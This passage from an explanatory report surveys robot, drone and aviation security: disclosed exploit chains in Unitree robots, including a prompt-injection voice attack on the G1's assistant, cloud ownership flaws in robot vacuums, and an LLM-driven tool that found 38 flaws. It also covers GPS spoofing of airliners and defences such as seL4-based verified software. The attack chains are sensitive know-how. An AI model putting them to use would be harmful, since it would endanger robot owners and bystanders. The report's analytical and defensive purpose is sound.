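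At 39C3, the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2025, speakers demonstrated the voice attack mentioned earlier. It combined prompt injection with a conventional permissions mistake in the software around the robot's assistant, which let the assistant's output reach the operating system with full privileges. The speakers also reported a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

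### Two disclosures by one researcher

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes the next audit, of a Go2 that Laflamme bought with a colleague, Ruikai Peng. They found their first flaw two days after the robot arrived. They had installed an older version of the firmware that still had the 2025 Bluetooth flaw, and used that flaw to get in and examine the robot's system. Known flaws can thus make it easier to find new ones, even after the maker has fixed the known ones in current versions.

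The Go2 lets owners write small programs for it. On one firmware version, its middleware accepted these programs from any device on the network without authentication and ran them as root. A newer version hid that channel, which stopped the attack, but on the same day two researchers found another way to reach the code. The phone app stores ready-made actions in a database on the phone. If someone alters an action there, the robot runs the altered version because it accepts data from the phone without checking it. The researchers tied both attacks to a button on the handheld controller, so each time the operator pressed it, the hostile program would run again.

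Unitree told them that version 1.1.13, released on February 24, 2026, contained the patches, and it began vetting the programs that users share on its marketplace. But the first flaw will probably stay open in the EDU models. Laflamme attributes this to the nature of that product, presumably because buyers such as robotics departments want to program the robot over the network.

By then, Unitree was treating researchers differently. It opened a formal disclosure programme in November 2025, and Laflamme found its staff prompt and professional but thought the security team needed more people. The process still went wrong once, when someone passed the confidential report outside the company without the researchers' consent. An outsider who did not know it was confidential then posted a link to it on X before a patch was available.

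Laflamme then turned to the humanoid, which took about three months, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The result, published on August 27, was two separate ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the G1 EDU's movement.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes the network route, which combines three weaknesses. A bridge passes messages from the local network into the robot's internal messaging without requiring a login. An encryption key never changes, and any program on the robot can read it. An upload function does not check where a file will be saved. An attacker can therefore place a file in a folder from which the robot runs scripts, then send a message that makes the robot run the file.

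The Bluetooth route starts with a setup message that the robot accepts from anyone nearby. The later steps need a secret key specific to that robot, which Unitree's cloud service gave to anyone with a valid Unitree account without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup code and send a network name too long for the memory reserved for it. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, a flaw known as a buffer overflow, and let the attacker run code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as needing no credentials, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) makes clear that the cloud step needed an account, though it could be anybody's.

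Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before publication. An attacker now needs an account tied to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. When The Hacker News reported on August 28, nobody had confirmed that any firmware version fixed the robot itself. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 4, 2026) adds that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on September 1. Laflamme says this version reportedly blocks the attack chain, but he has not checked. He earned $6,700 in bounties from Unitree for the work.

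Laflamme also showed one compromised G1 attacking another in the same room, and headlines about robots infecting each other followed. The July cloud repair blocks that exact demonstration. The test proves that an attack can pass from robot to robot, but an outbreak requires each compromised robot to compromise more than one other on average. Suppose each comes within range of four others, half of them lack the update, and the attack works 60% of the time. Each robot then infects 1.2 more, and the outbreak grows slowly. If only a quarter lack the update, each infects 0.6 more and the outbreak dies out. These numbers are hypothetical, since a test of two robots in one room can't measure them. Identical humanoids sharing a laboratory would be at greater risk than those scattered across a city.

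### Cloud services that did not check ownership

Before passing on a command, a cloud service has to check that the caller is a genuine customer or device and that the caller may control that particular machine. Unitree's key service did only the first check. Several makers of household robots made much the same mistake, and their machines were reachable from anywhere with an internet connection.

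Each Shark robot vacuum carried a digital certificate that identified it to the cloud. According to Modern Robotics, the certificates had such broad permissions that someone with the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher who goes by tokay0 bought two vacuums and used one to control the other. On models with the hardware, he could also access the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

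He then watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of which gave the type of reply associated with the command feature. Hijacking was demonstrated on only one vacuum, and the larger figures estimate how many others were exposed.

In February 2026, The Verge reported that the owner of a DJI Romo robot vacuum, while trying to drive it with a game controller, accidentally found that his login also worked on about 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. DJI said it had fixed the problem with two updates that month. The shared login in Yarbo's phone apps, described earlier, was a cruder version of this weakness because it prevented the servers from telling customers apart.

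These faults expose the most machines, but some are the quickest to repair. SharkNinja changed the permissions on its servers, a fix the researcher recorded on July 20, 2026, and owners did not have to install anything. Unitree's ownership check worked the same way. A password built into every app or robot takes longer to replace because the maker must give each customer or machine a new one before switching off the old one.

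### An unrepaired robot dog

The Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics is a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. Three Spanish researchers found three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app, according to Modern Robotics' summary of an INCIBE advisory.

The first flaw let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page and control system without a login. They could then watch through the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and trigger the emergency stop. The second let a modified app join a live session alongside the real operator without being noticed. The third let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and prevent them from taking back control. The third flaw may be the most serious for people standing near the robot, because taking back control is the usual remedy for the other two.

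The advisory lists no fix so far. Until there is one, an owner's main protection is to keep strangers off the robot's Wi-Fi. This is a real obstacle for a passer-by but a smaller one for someone who works at the same site. Publishing the flaws before a fix exists lets owners know to take that precaution, but it also helps attackers find the flaws.

### Thirty-eight flaws found with an AI tool

The 2026 study in Apa's comparison, *Cybersecurity AI* by Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, was also an experiment in how to do audits. The researchers examined the three consumer robots with CAI, an open-source program in which a language model plans and runs security tests. They gave CAI access to each robot and the product's name, but no documentation. CAI looked for interfaces, probed them and built working attacks where it could. People guided the process and stepped in when a test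 reached a maker's cloud servers.

| Robot | Flaws | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | A debugging service gives root access without a login, and the whole fleet shares one cloud password |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | Any device in Bluetooth range can connect and send commands, which include motor control |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Any device in Bluetooth range can control the motors or write replacement firmware |

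The lawnmower's shared password led the team to a server that still had its default administrator login. The team counted 267 connected mowers there and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. It also found that another outside client had stayed connected to the server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. Audits rarely come this close to showing that someone has exploited a flaw, but the evidence does not show whether the client was an intruder, another researcher or someone working for the company.

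The team inferred some of the physical dangers. According to the study, a stranger up to 70 metres away could switch off the window cleaner's suction while it clings to the glass. The team sent motor commands without a login, but took the distance from the radio module's datasheet. The team also read the exoskeleton's code and found a possible error that might reverse the motor settings, but did not confirm it with a working attack.

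CAI took about 7 hours to assess the three robots, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the times are not controlled measurements. In their abstract, they claim that finding the flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research. The study's own figures are evidence against this. An independent team assessed the exoskeleton without CAI in about five hours and got similar results, so these flaws were easy for skilled people to find as well.

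The study did not test the more important claim, that anyone with such a tool can now do what used to take a specialist. Experienced professionals ran CAI, and three of the paper's authors, Apa, Laflamme and Peng, had broken into robots before. People with that experience would know which lead to follow and when the model was mistaken. A direct test would give CAI to people with no security training and compare the flaws they found with those a similar group found in the same robots without it.

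Even so, the claim is plausible, because connecting to a service that requires no password takes little skill once a person or program has found it. Other work suggests that AI is getting good at finding such flaws. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models, when directed at a body of code, found 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports the same advantage for internet-connected devices in general. AI does not remove the need to get within Bluetooth range of an exoskeleton or to have a robot to practise on.

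Alias Robotics develops CAI and the Robot Immune System, a product that protects robots. A European grant for the Robot Immune System partly funded the study, which concludes that robots need AI-based defences. The company's stake in that conclusion is mainly a reason for caution about the time comparison, which the team estimated, and the severity ratings, which the team assigned. The team rated 30 of the 38 flaws critical or high. The stake casts little doubt on the flaws themselves, because others can reproduce them.

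Independent review can change such ratings considerably. invidis' *Found, but not fixed* (2026), an article on the security of digital signs, cites a comparison in which 45% of AI findings were initially rated high or critical, but only 26% were after people checked them. The three AI models in that comparison shared just one result out of 121, so a different model might have produced a rather different list for the same lawnmower.

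Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports or outside security research. The team then decided not to request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws, arguing that the CVE system mostly gives researchers credentials and does little to get products repaired. Counts of robot flaws based on CVE numbers will therefore omit these 38.

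### What a database of flaws can count

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security firm VicOne helped to build it. Modern Robotics gives the results of its first analysis, which covers data up to November 16:

| Finding | Records | Share |
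|---|---|---|
| All records: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robots: attack possible over a network, with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots: serious physical effects possible, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The first row is weaker evidence about robots than it seems, because 879 of the 1,134 records are not specific to them. Only 8 of the assessed records describe an attack that requires touching the hardware. That fits the audits above, but it may partly reflect what auditors look for, since flaws that can be exploited from a distance get more attention.

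The figure for repairs needs similar care. "No confirmed evidence of a fix" covers flaws the maker has ignored, flaws it has repaired without saying so, and cases such as the G1's firmware, where a repair reportedly exists but the flaw's discoverer has not tested it. The repair rate also depends on how recent the flaws are, because a batch of new discoveries lowers it even if makers work as fast as before. The same analysis found evidence of a fix for 90% of flaws in AI software, whereas invidis reports that software projects had repaired only about 600 of more than 5,000 flaws Anthropic had reported to them by early November.

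The number of recorded flaws mostly reflects how much effort people have put into finding them. Researchers concentrate on Unitree primarily because its robots are available and affordable, Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE RAS. A two-person team can afford a Go2, but few such teams can afford a Vision 60. If researchers find half of the 100 flaws in one maker's robots but only a tenth of the 300 in another's, the safer robots will have 50 recorded flaws and the more dangerous ones 30.

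A single team can also cause a burst of recorded flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) describes a flaw in Mobile Industrial Robots machines that exposed indoor maps, and it refers to closely numbered records on the same robots. Alias Robotics, which has authority to assign CVEs, issued the number. The entry also shows that Alias had issued no records in the latest 180 days. A chart of CVEs by year would show a jump in 2020 and a lull later, but neither would be strong evidence of how secure the robots were.

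Attacks on water equipment are better documented than attacks on robots, and they show that ranking suppliers by number of flaws would have directed attention to the wrong one. TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* describes an investigation in which the supplier Advantech had the most critical vulnerabilities, but none of them was on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. Unitronics had only two relevant advisories, yet attackers got into at least 75 of its controllers through default or missing passwords.

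Alias Robotics started a similar project, the Robot Vulnerability Database, in 2019, arguing that CVE records held too little information for the purpose. In a forum thread titled *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a supporter of the project pointed out that the CVE list gives an identifier, a short description and some links, but nothing on risk, impact or repair. The supporter also doubted that many robot engineers read the list. The new database was meant to add the missing details and a severity score suited to robots.

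The 2019 database opened with more than 280 flaws, compared with 255 robot-specific records in the 2026 analysis. Robots have hardly become safer since 2019. The older list included weaknesses and bugs as well as confirmed vulnerabilities, and the two projects define "robot" differently. Counting rules can greatly change the total, even for one company. Before the conference in August 2026, VicOne said it had tracked "more than 20" public incidents and disclosures in AI-driven machines over 18 months, while the database it helped build contains 1,134 records. The firm sells security for such machines and, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, can also issue CVE numbers for them, so it has some influence over what later counts will contain.

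Upkeep of the 2019 database is also a problem. An April 2025 snapshot by the software index Ecosyste.ms showed 227 open entries, and the database's files had last been changed in June 2024. An owner cannot easily tell whether an open entry describes a robot that is still vulnerable or one that nobody has checked again.

Counts would be more informative if independent teams audited the same robot and compared their lists. Suppose two teams each find 40 flaws. If 20 appear on both lists, each team has found half of the other's flaws, which suggests that 40 is about half of the total, or around 80 flaws in all. If only 2 appear on both, the estimate rises to 800. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For software, the estimate tends to be too low because every team finds the obvious flaws first, but it would still give some indication of how many flaws are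 missing from every database.

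## Attacks and interference recorded in real use

Attackers outside the laboratory rarely publish their methods, so the record of real attacks comes from press reports, military statements, regulators' counts and the signals that aircraft broadcast. An event is confirmed if the victim, the owner or independent measurements establish that it happened, officially attributed if a government or international body has also named who did it, and only claimed if the only evidence is a statement by the attacker or another interested party. Parts of the same incident can have different grades.

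### The American drone that Iran captured

In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone that had come down near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. President Obama confirmed the capture by acknowledging the loss and asking for the drone back, but claims about how Iran got it are unconfirmed.

Iran's government announced that its cyberwarfare unit had taken over the drone and landed it. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iran jammed the control links, which made the drone fall back on its autopilot, and then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The Pentagon said only that operators had lost control during a mission over western Afghanistan. An unnamed US official said there was no indication of hostile fire.

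The drone looked largely intact. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, argued that this ruled out an engine or navigation failure, so the cause was either an electronic attack or a glitch in the command system. But US officials said the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled and painted it for display, which would undercut his argument.

American engineers also objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors. This weakens the Iranian engineer's story but doesn't refute it, because inertial positions drift and designers often correct them by satellite. The landing is a bigger problem for the story, because the Texas team found precise steering very hard in its trials six months later. A lost data link followed by a rough descent is an explanation that needs fewer assumptions, and at least one US source conceded that Iran could have interrupted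 the link.

### Video that anyone could watch

The interception of drone video in Iraq is better established. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2009 that US forces had found recorded Predator footage on militants' laptops. The militants had captured the video with a $26 program sold for downloading films and music from satellite broadcasts. The drones transmitted their video unencrypted, so anyone with a dish and the program could watch it. US officials confirmed the problem and said they had no evidence that militants had controlled a drone or interfered with a flight.

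Someone who can watch a drone's video feed knows when to hide. The Pentagon had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed local opponents would not know how to exploit it.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam drones every day and openly acknowledge it. Most jamming targets either the drone's radio link to its pilot or its satellite signal. The pilot's video breaks up, and the drone drifts, lands or crashes.

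Figures for drone losses are less precise. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They reported that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, but their loss figure covers all causes. In February 2025 they estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video headset, failed to reach their targets. Jamming caused an unknown share of those failures.

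Takeovers are less well documented. Ukraine says it feeds false satellite navigation signals to Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones, and some of these have strayed into Belarus, which is consistent with spoofing. The Ukrainian air force's count of drones that disappear without being shot down includes decoys that carry no warhead and may run out of fuel. Some diversions are therefore well supported, but the totals are only claims. Reports that someone seized an enemy drone and landed it intact usually rely on the captor's account.

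Both sides have responded by relying less on radio. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block. Others carry a small computer that tracks a target in the camera image. The pilot selects the target, such as a vehicle, while the link still works, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming is often strongest. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures do not come from controlled trials, and developers have a reason to favour the higher ones. A large gain is still plausible, because the drone does not need a radio signal in its final seconds.

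### How many airliners are affected

Interference with airliners' satellite navigation is the best-documented attack in this field, because aircraft continually broadcast their position and an estimate of how reliable it is. Anyone with a suitable receiver can record these broadcasts.

The published counts measure different things. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, uses data recorded by the aircraft of airlines in a data-sharing programme. It also gives trends in the incidents that airlines report. *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), from the UN's aviation agency ICAO, contains counts by six countries around the Baltic. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, counts reported spoofing, and RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing*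 (2026) repeats EASA's figure from *Aviation Week*. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) quotes a daily total from Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IATA, aircraft data | GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024, 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
| IATA, incident reports | Change from 2023 to 2025 | Jamming up 67%, spoofing up 193% |
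| ICAO | Affected flights in six Baltic and northern European regions, January–April 2025 | 122,607, including 27.4% of all flights in April |
| RNT Foundation, citing EASA | Reported spoofing in 2025 | About 6,000 incidents, 25% of them on approach |
| Hunt, quoting Figuet | Affected flights, April 2026 | About 900 a day |

The totals are hard to reconcile. The Baltic count for April 2025 averages nearly 1,400 flights a day in six regions, more than Figuet's overall figure a year later. Different thresholds for calling a flight "affected" are a likelier explanation than a sudden drop in interference.

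Recorded GPS losses rose by only about 2% in 2025, but this count can miss spoofing, which gives a receiver a false position rather than no position. The small rise therefore does not show that interference has levelled off. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

Pilots' reports, by contrast, undercount interference because many crews never file one. *Aviation Week* gave an estimate of 50 spoofing events for each report, at which rate EASA's 6,000 reports would represent 300,000 events. A recent jamming case suggests a smaller gap. On November 9, 2026, about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands lost reliable GPS for some twenty minutes, and seven bound for Schiphol reported it, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). That is about one report for every seven aircraft, although crews approaching a busy airport may be unusually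 likely to report a problem.

### What happens in the cockpit

Many aircraft systems share the satellite receiver, so a false position spreads to them. The ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map. If a spoofer shifts the position onto a mountain, the system can issue a pull-up warning while the aircraft is at a safe height. IATA lists both this error and its opposite. The opposite is more dangerous, because a false position over flat land could suppress a genuine warning.

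The aircraft then broadcasts the false position to controllers and to other aircraft. Text messages between pilots and controllers rely on satellite time, so a shifted clock can cut them off. These effects can continue after the aircraft leaves the area. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often needed more than 30 minutes to recover, during which an airliner covers roughly 400 kilometres. ICAO describes an Air India flight to Amsterdam in November 2024 that encountered spoofing near Smolensk and Rostov before reaching European airspace.

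When satellite navigation (GNSS) is disrupted, pilots can still fly the aircraft and navigate by inertial sensors, ground beacons and radar. But Franklin's EASA safety article *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) notes that crews may not know at first whether they face interference or a fault in their own aircraft. Checking takes attention, often when the crew is already busy. Ground beacons also need calibration flights, and EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) reports that very severe interference has disrupted these flights.

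False alarms lead some pilots to switch off the terrain warning, Hunt reports, and the US aviation regulator warns that trust in these systems is hard to regain. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, shares that worry but considers the interference an operational nuisance that passengers need not fear. In one recent case, a Finnair flight to Kirkenes in northern Norway needed a second landing attempt. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026 by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that attacks on aviation communications, including spoofing and jamming, have delayed flights and put safety at risk at airports.

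On December 25, 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet lost GPS near Grozny, failed twice to land in fog, turned back and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles aimed at a Ukrainian drone had exploded near the aircraft. Figuet and Ramsey Faragher, head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, told Hunt that the aircraft would probably have landed before the explosions if GPS had worked. Kazakhstan's preliminary report confirms the loss of GPS, but the link between that loss and the deaths is expert judgement.

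In May 2026, a medical flight crashed in New Mexico's Capitan Mountains, killing all four people on board. The military was running GPS-interference tests at nearby White Sands at the time, and US investigators are examining whether the jamming played a part.

### Interference meant for someone else

Interference with airliners is usually a side effect of military defence. Armies transmit jamming and false positions to protect bases and cities from drones and guided missiles, and these signals travel beyond the battlefield. Satellite signals are extremely faint after travelling more than 20,000 kilometres, and ICAO's paper reports interference measured at at least ten times the strength of the strongest genuine signals. Airliners are also exposed because they fly high, where fewer hills and buildings block the interference.

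IATA says militaries are the largest source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation. India's military used electronic warfare against Pakistani aircraft in May 2025. Spoofing has since spread from the border into civilian airspace, and more than 10% of flights in the Delhi region have reported it, according to a report that Inside GNSS summarises.

The six states affected by interference in the Baltic triangulated the signals to sites including Kaliningrad, Pskov and St Petersburg. Those states are in dispute with Russia, but a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio, also concluded that the source was on Russian territory. In October 2025, the ICAO Assembly condemned both Russia and North Korea for interference.

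Locating a transmitter does not establish its purpose. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) reports that Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas spoofing trials, attributes much of the Russian interference to the war but considers signals from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, more likely to be offensive. The evidence in the Dutch case is even weaker. One analysis placed a possible jammer at sea, north of the island of Texel, while six Russian-flagged ships were in the area. Dutch air traffic control considers jamming likely, but nobody has established who was responsible.

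### Hijacked vacuum cleaners

The clearest hijackings of ground robots happened in American homes. In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in Minnesota, Los Angeles and El Paso within five days, according to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024). The hackers shouted abuse through the speakers and used one robot to chase its owner's dog. The Minnesota owner, Daniel Swenson, saw in the app that someone was using the camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon began moving again.

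Ecovacs confirmed that an unauthorised person had obtained Swenson's account and password. The company thought the intruder had probably used credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from other websites. A four-digit PIN was also supposed to protect the camera and remote control, but only the phone app checked it, not the server or the robot, so a modified app could skip it. Two researchers had warned Ecovacs and then demonstrated the bypass in December 2023, five months before the attacks.

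The intrusion is confirmed and the exact method has probably been identified, but the attacker and the number of victims are unknown. The owners noticed because the intruders shouted. Someone who wanted to watch quietly could have disabled the camera's warning sound remotely, and would probably not appear in any record.

No comparable hijacking of a robot in a factory, hospital, delivery fleet or police force is widely known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Attackers can also stop industrial robots without hacking the robots themselves. When Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems after a cyberattack in 2025, its car plants and their robots stopped for weeks. Plants normally record such an attack as a break-in to their IT network, whatever its effect on the robots.

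### Attacks on learned components

There is also no widely known, confirmed case of an attacker using an adversarial example, poisoning or prompt injection against a deployed robot or aircraft. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes a knife-wielding robot arm from the laboratory demonstration covered earlier, whose makers wanted to publicise the weakness. Ghazanfari and colleagues list adversarial patches among the threats to air taxis, but unlike GPS jamming, these patches have no documented record of use against aircraft in service.

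From 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers parked with car tyres spread over their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that recognise targets by matching images. That is an official's interpretation, and no public evidence shows that the tyres made a missile miss. The missiles may also have matched images with conventional software rather than AI.

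The same year, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones, which cost them almost nothing, on the bonnets. This exploited the cars' cautious programming. It was not an adversarial example, because the cars correctly detected an object.

### Explaining the gap

Laboratory attacks on learned components have not appeared in the field, probably mainly because attackers have easier conventional methods. The vacuum hijackers needed a password and a way around the PIN, and the Iraqi militants needed a $26 program, so neither group had to fool a camera. If so, attackers will turn to learned components once makers block the easier methods, as Ukraine's cable-guided and self-steering drones are doing with jamming.

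Until recently, few robots in service took instructions from a language model, so attackers had almost nothing to target with prompt injection. This scarcity of targets cannot explain the whole gap, because tracking drones like the three that the printed umbrella fooled have been on sale for years.

Poor logging could hide attacks, since a false obstacle can look like a real one in a robot's log. Independent researchers can count interference with airliners over the Baltic flight by flight because the aircraft broadcast the evidence, whereas a warehouse robot sends its data only to its owner and perhaps its maker.

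Military secrecy is a strong explanation for the lack of reported attacks that mislead the AI models in military drones. An army that found a pattern that misled enemy drones would keep it secret so that the enemy did not retrain the model. Secrecy does not explain the lack of reports about household robots, whose owners have no such reason to keep quiet.

Without a duty to report break-ins, civilian operators may choose not to disclose them. But a duty alone does not guarantee a public record. A long-standing treaty requires countries to investigate airliner accidents, yet IATA found that they completed only 63% of the reports for 2019–2023 as required, with regional rates ranging from 19% in Africa to 81% in Russia and its neighbours.

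There are also too few well-documented attacks on robots to rule much out. If 20 confirmed attacks were a fair sample and none involved a learned component, the true share that did could still be as high as about 14%. The sample is unlikely to be fair. Self-steering drones in Ukraine use learned components, the enemy has a strong motive to attack them, and both armies conceal their methods, so the first hostile use of an adversarial pattern may already have happened there without becoming public.

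## Trials of defences

Most attackers in the field have used conventional weaknesses. In the 2010s, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put one defence against those weaknesses through an unusually hard test. Its researchers rebuilt the software of two aircraft, and professional hackers attacked the aircraft before and after the rebuild.

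### Two aircraft rebuilt on verified software

The aircraft were a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Both were easy targets at first. The red team hijacked the quadcopter through its unencrypted radio link. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. The team could then have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

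Each aircraft has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and drives the controls, and a mission computer, which handles the ground link and the camera. The helicopter's mission software was one large Linux application, so a break-in at any point gave access to all of it. Boeing's engineers changed it in four steps:

1. They ran the old software unchanged in a virtual machine on top of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. This added no security by itself.
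2. They split the software across several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as communications and cryptography, in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors.
4. They analysed how much protection the whole design gave, including what a compromised part could still do to the others.

The security depends mainly on seL4. A machine-checked proof shows that its 10,000 lines of code meet their specification. Further proofs show that a program on seL4 cannot read or change another program's data unless the access policy allows it. A hacked camera program therefore stays in its own compartment, however many flaws it contains.

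The quadcopter needed more rewriting. DARPA's *HACMS* puts it at about 80,000 of 100,000 lines.

The red team had all the design documents, source code and analysis results, which few real attackers would have. It spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and failed to get in. DARPA then gave the team root access to the camera's compartment, to simulate a successful attack on the old software there, and the team could not break out of the compartment.

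In February 2017, the attacks continued in flight over Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. One attack used rogue camera software to try to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace, and another used a virus on a USB device inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely. The red team found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

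This is strong evidence, because the attackers had succeeded against the original machines and knew more about the new ones. DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system since. That is weaker evidence for the helicopter, since few outsiders have had one to attack. More people have been able to attack the quadcopter, at the DEF CON hacker conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how hackers entered a conventional version through its camera, overwrote its encryption keys and flew it to their own base, while the verified version withstood attack.

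### What the proofs left out

The proofs do not cover jamming or timing channels. In a timing channel, the time an operation takes can reveal information about one program to another. The proofs also depend on the hardware working correctly and on nobody being able to break the encryption. Only an informal argument connects the formal proofs about the kernel to the security of the whole aircraft.

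The quadcopter was also still vulnerable to false sensor data. The team generated its Kalman filters in Ivory, which protects them from memory errors, but they would still follow a slow false drift in the satellite signal.

Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to. An intruder at the ground station could therefore give the same commands. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) address this with a monitor that checks each command against rules before the autopilot receives it. For example, the monitor can block a command to open the parachute while the drone is climbing. It runs on seL4, so an attacker who has also compromised the drone's network software cannot bypass it.

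The team built this defence in simulation for two common autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, and considers the extra computing load acceptable. It tested three known kinds of misuse for which it had written rules, so the tests did not include an attacker who adapts. Writing enough rules is the hard part, because some settings are safe separately but dangerous together. Amorim and colleagues count 200 settings that a ground station can change on PX4, which makes 19,900 possible pairs.

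### Cost, and what came later

Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* puts the cost of the aircraft project at US$18 million over four and a half years. Much of the effort went into tools that later projects can reuse. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* argues that formally verifying such systems can now cost less than traditional testing, though the paper comes from the team that developed seL4. Boeing's engineers did most of the helicopter work with some help from the researchers, so a company does not need a large staff of proof specialists to use the method.

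Few others have adopted this approach. Amorim and colleagues note that the project's verified autopilot was never widely used, and that seL4 lacks basic features such as a file system. DARPA's 42-month PROVERS programme is meant to let ordinary software developers use these methods (*Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*). As part of it, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing software for a multi-drone surveillance mission in a virtual machine on seL4, in a simulation with real hardware. This resembles the first step on the helicopter, and most of the verification has yet to be done. The US Air Force also plans to use tools of this kind on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025).

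In May 2026, nine years after the helicopter flight, the Pentagon was still working on a strategy to bring formal methods into normal use (talk by Shull, 2026, in *Provable Security*). A speaker at the seL4 Summit (2026) argued that wider adoption now matters far more than stronger proofs, and that AI is quickly reducing the skill required.

### SABER's red team for military AI

HACMS did little to secure learned components. DARPA's SABER programme focuses on them, but it is assembling attackers and has no defence of its own to test. It is doing so because, according to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risk to military systems is largely unknown.

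The red team will combine hacking, electronic warfare and physical tricks such as adversarial objects. It will target self-driving ground vehicles with cameras and lidar, and drones with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team must consider effects on several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about its targets. The trials could therefore measure how much an attack depends on inside knowledge, which the umbrella experiment could only suggest.

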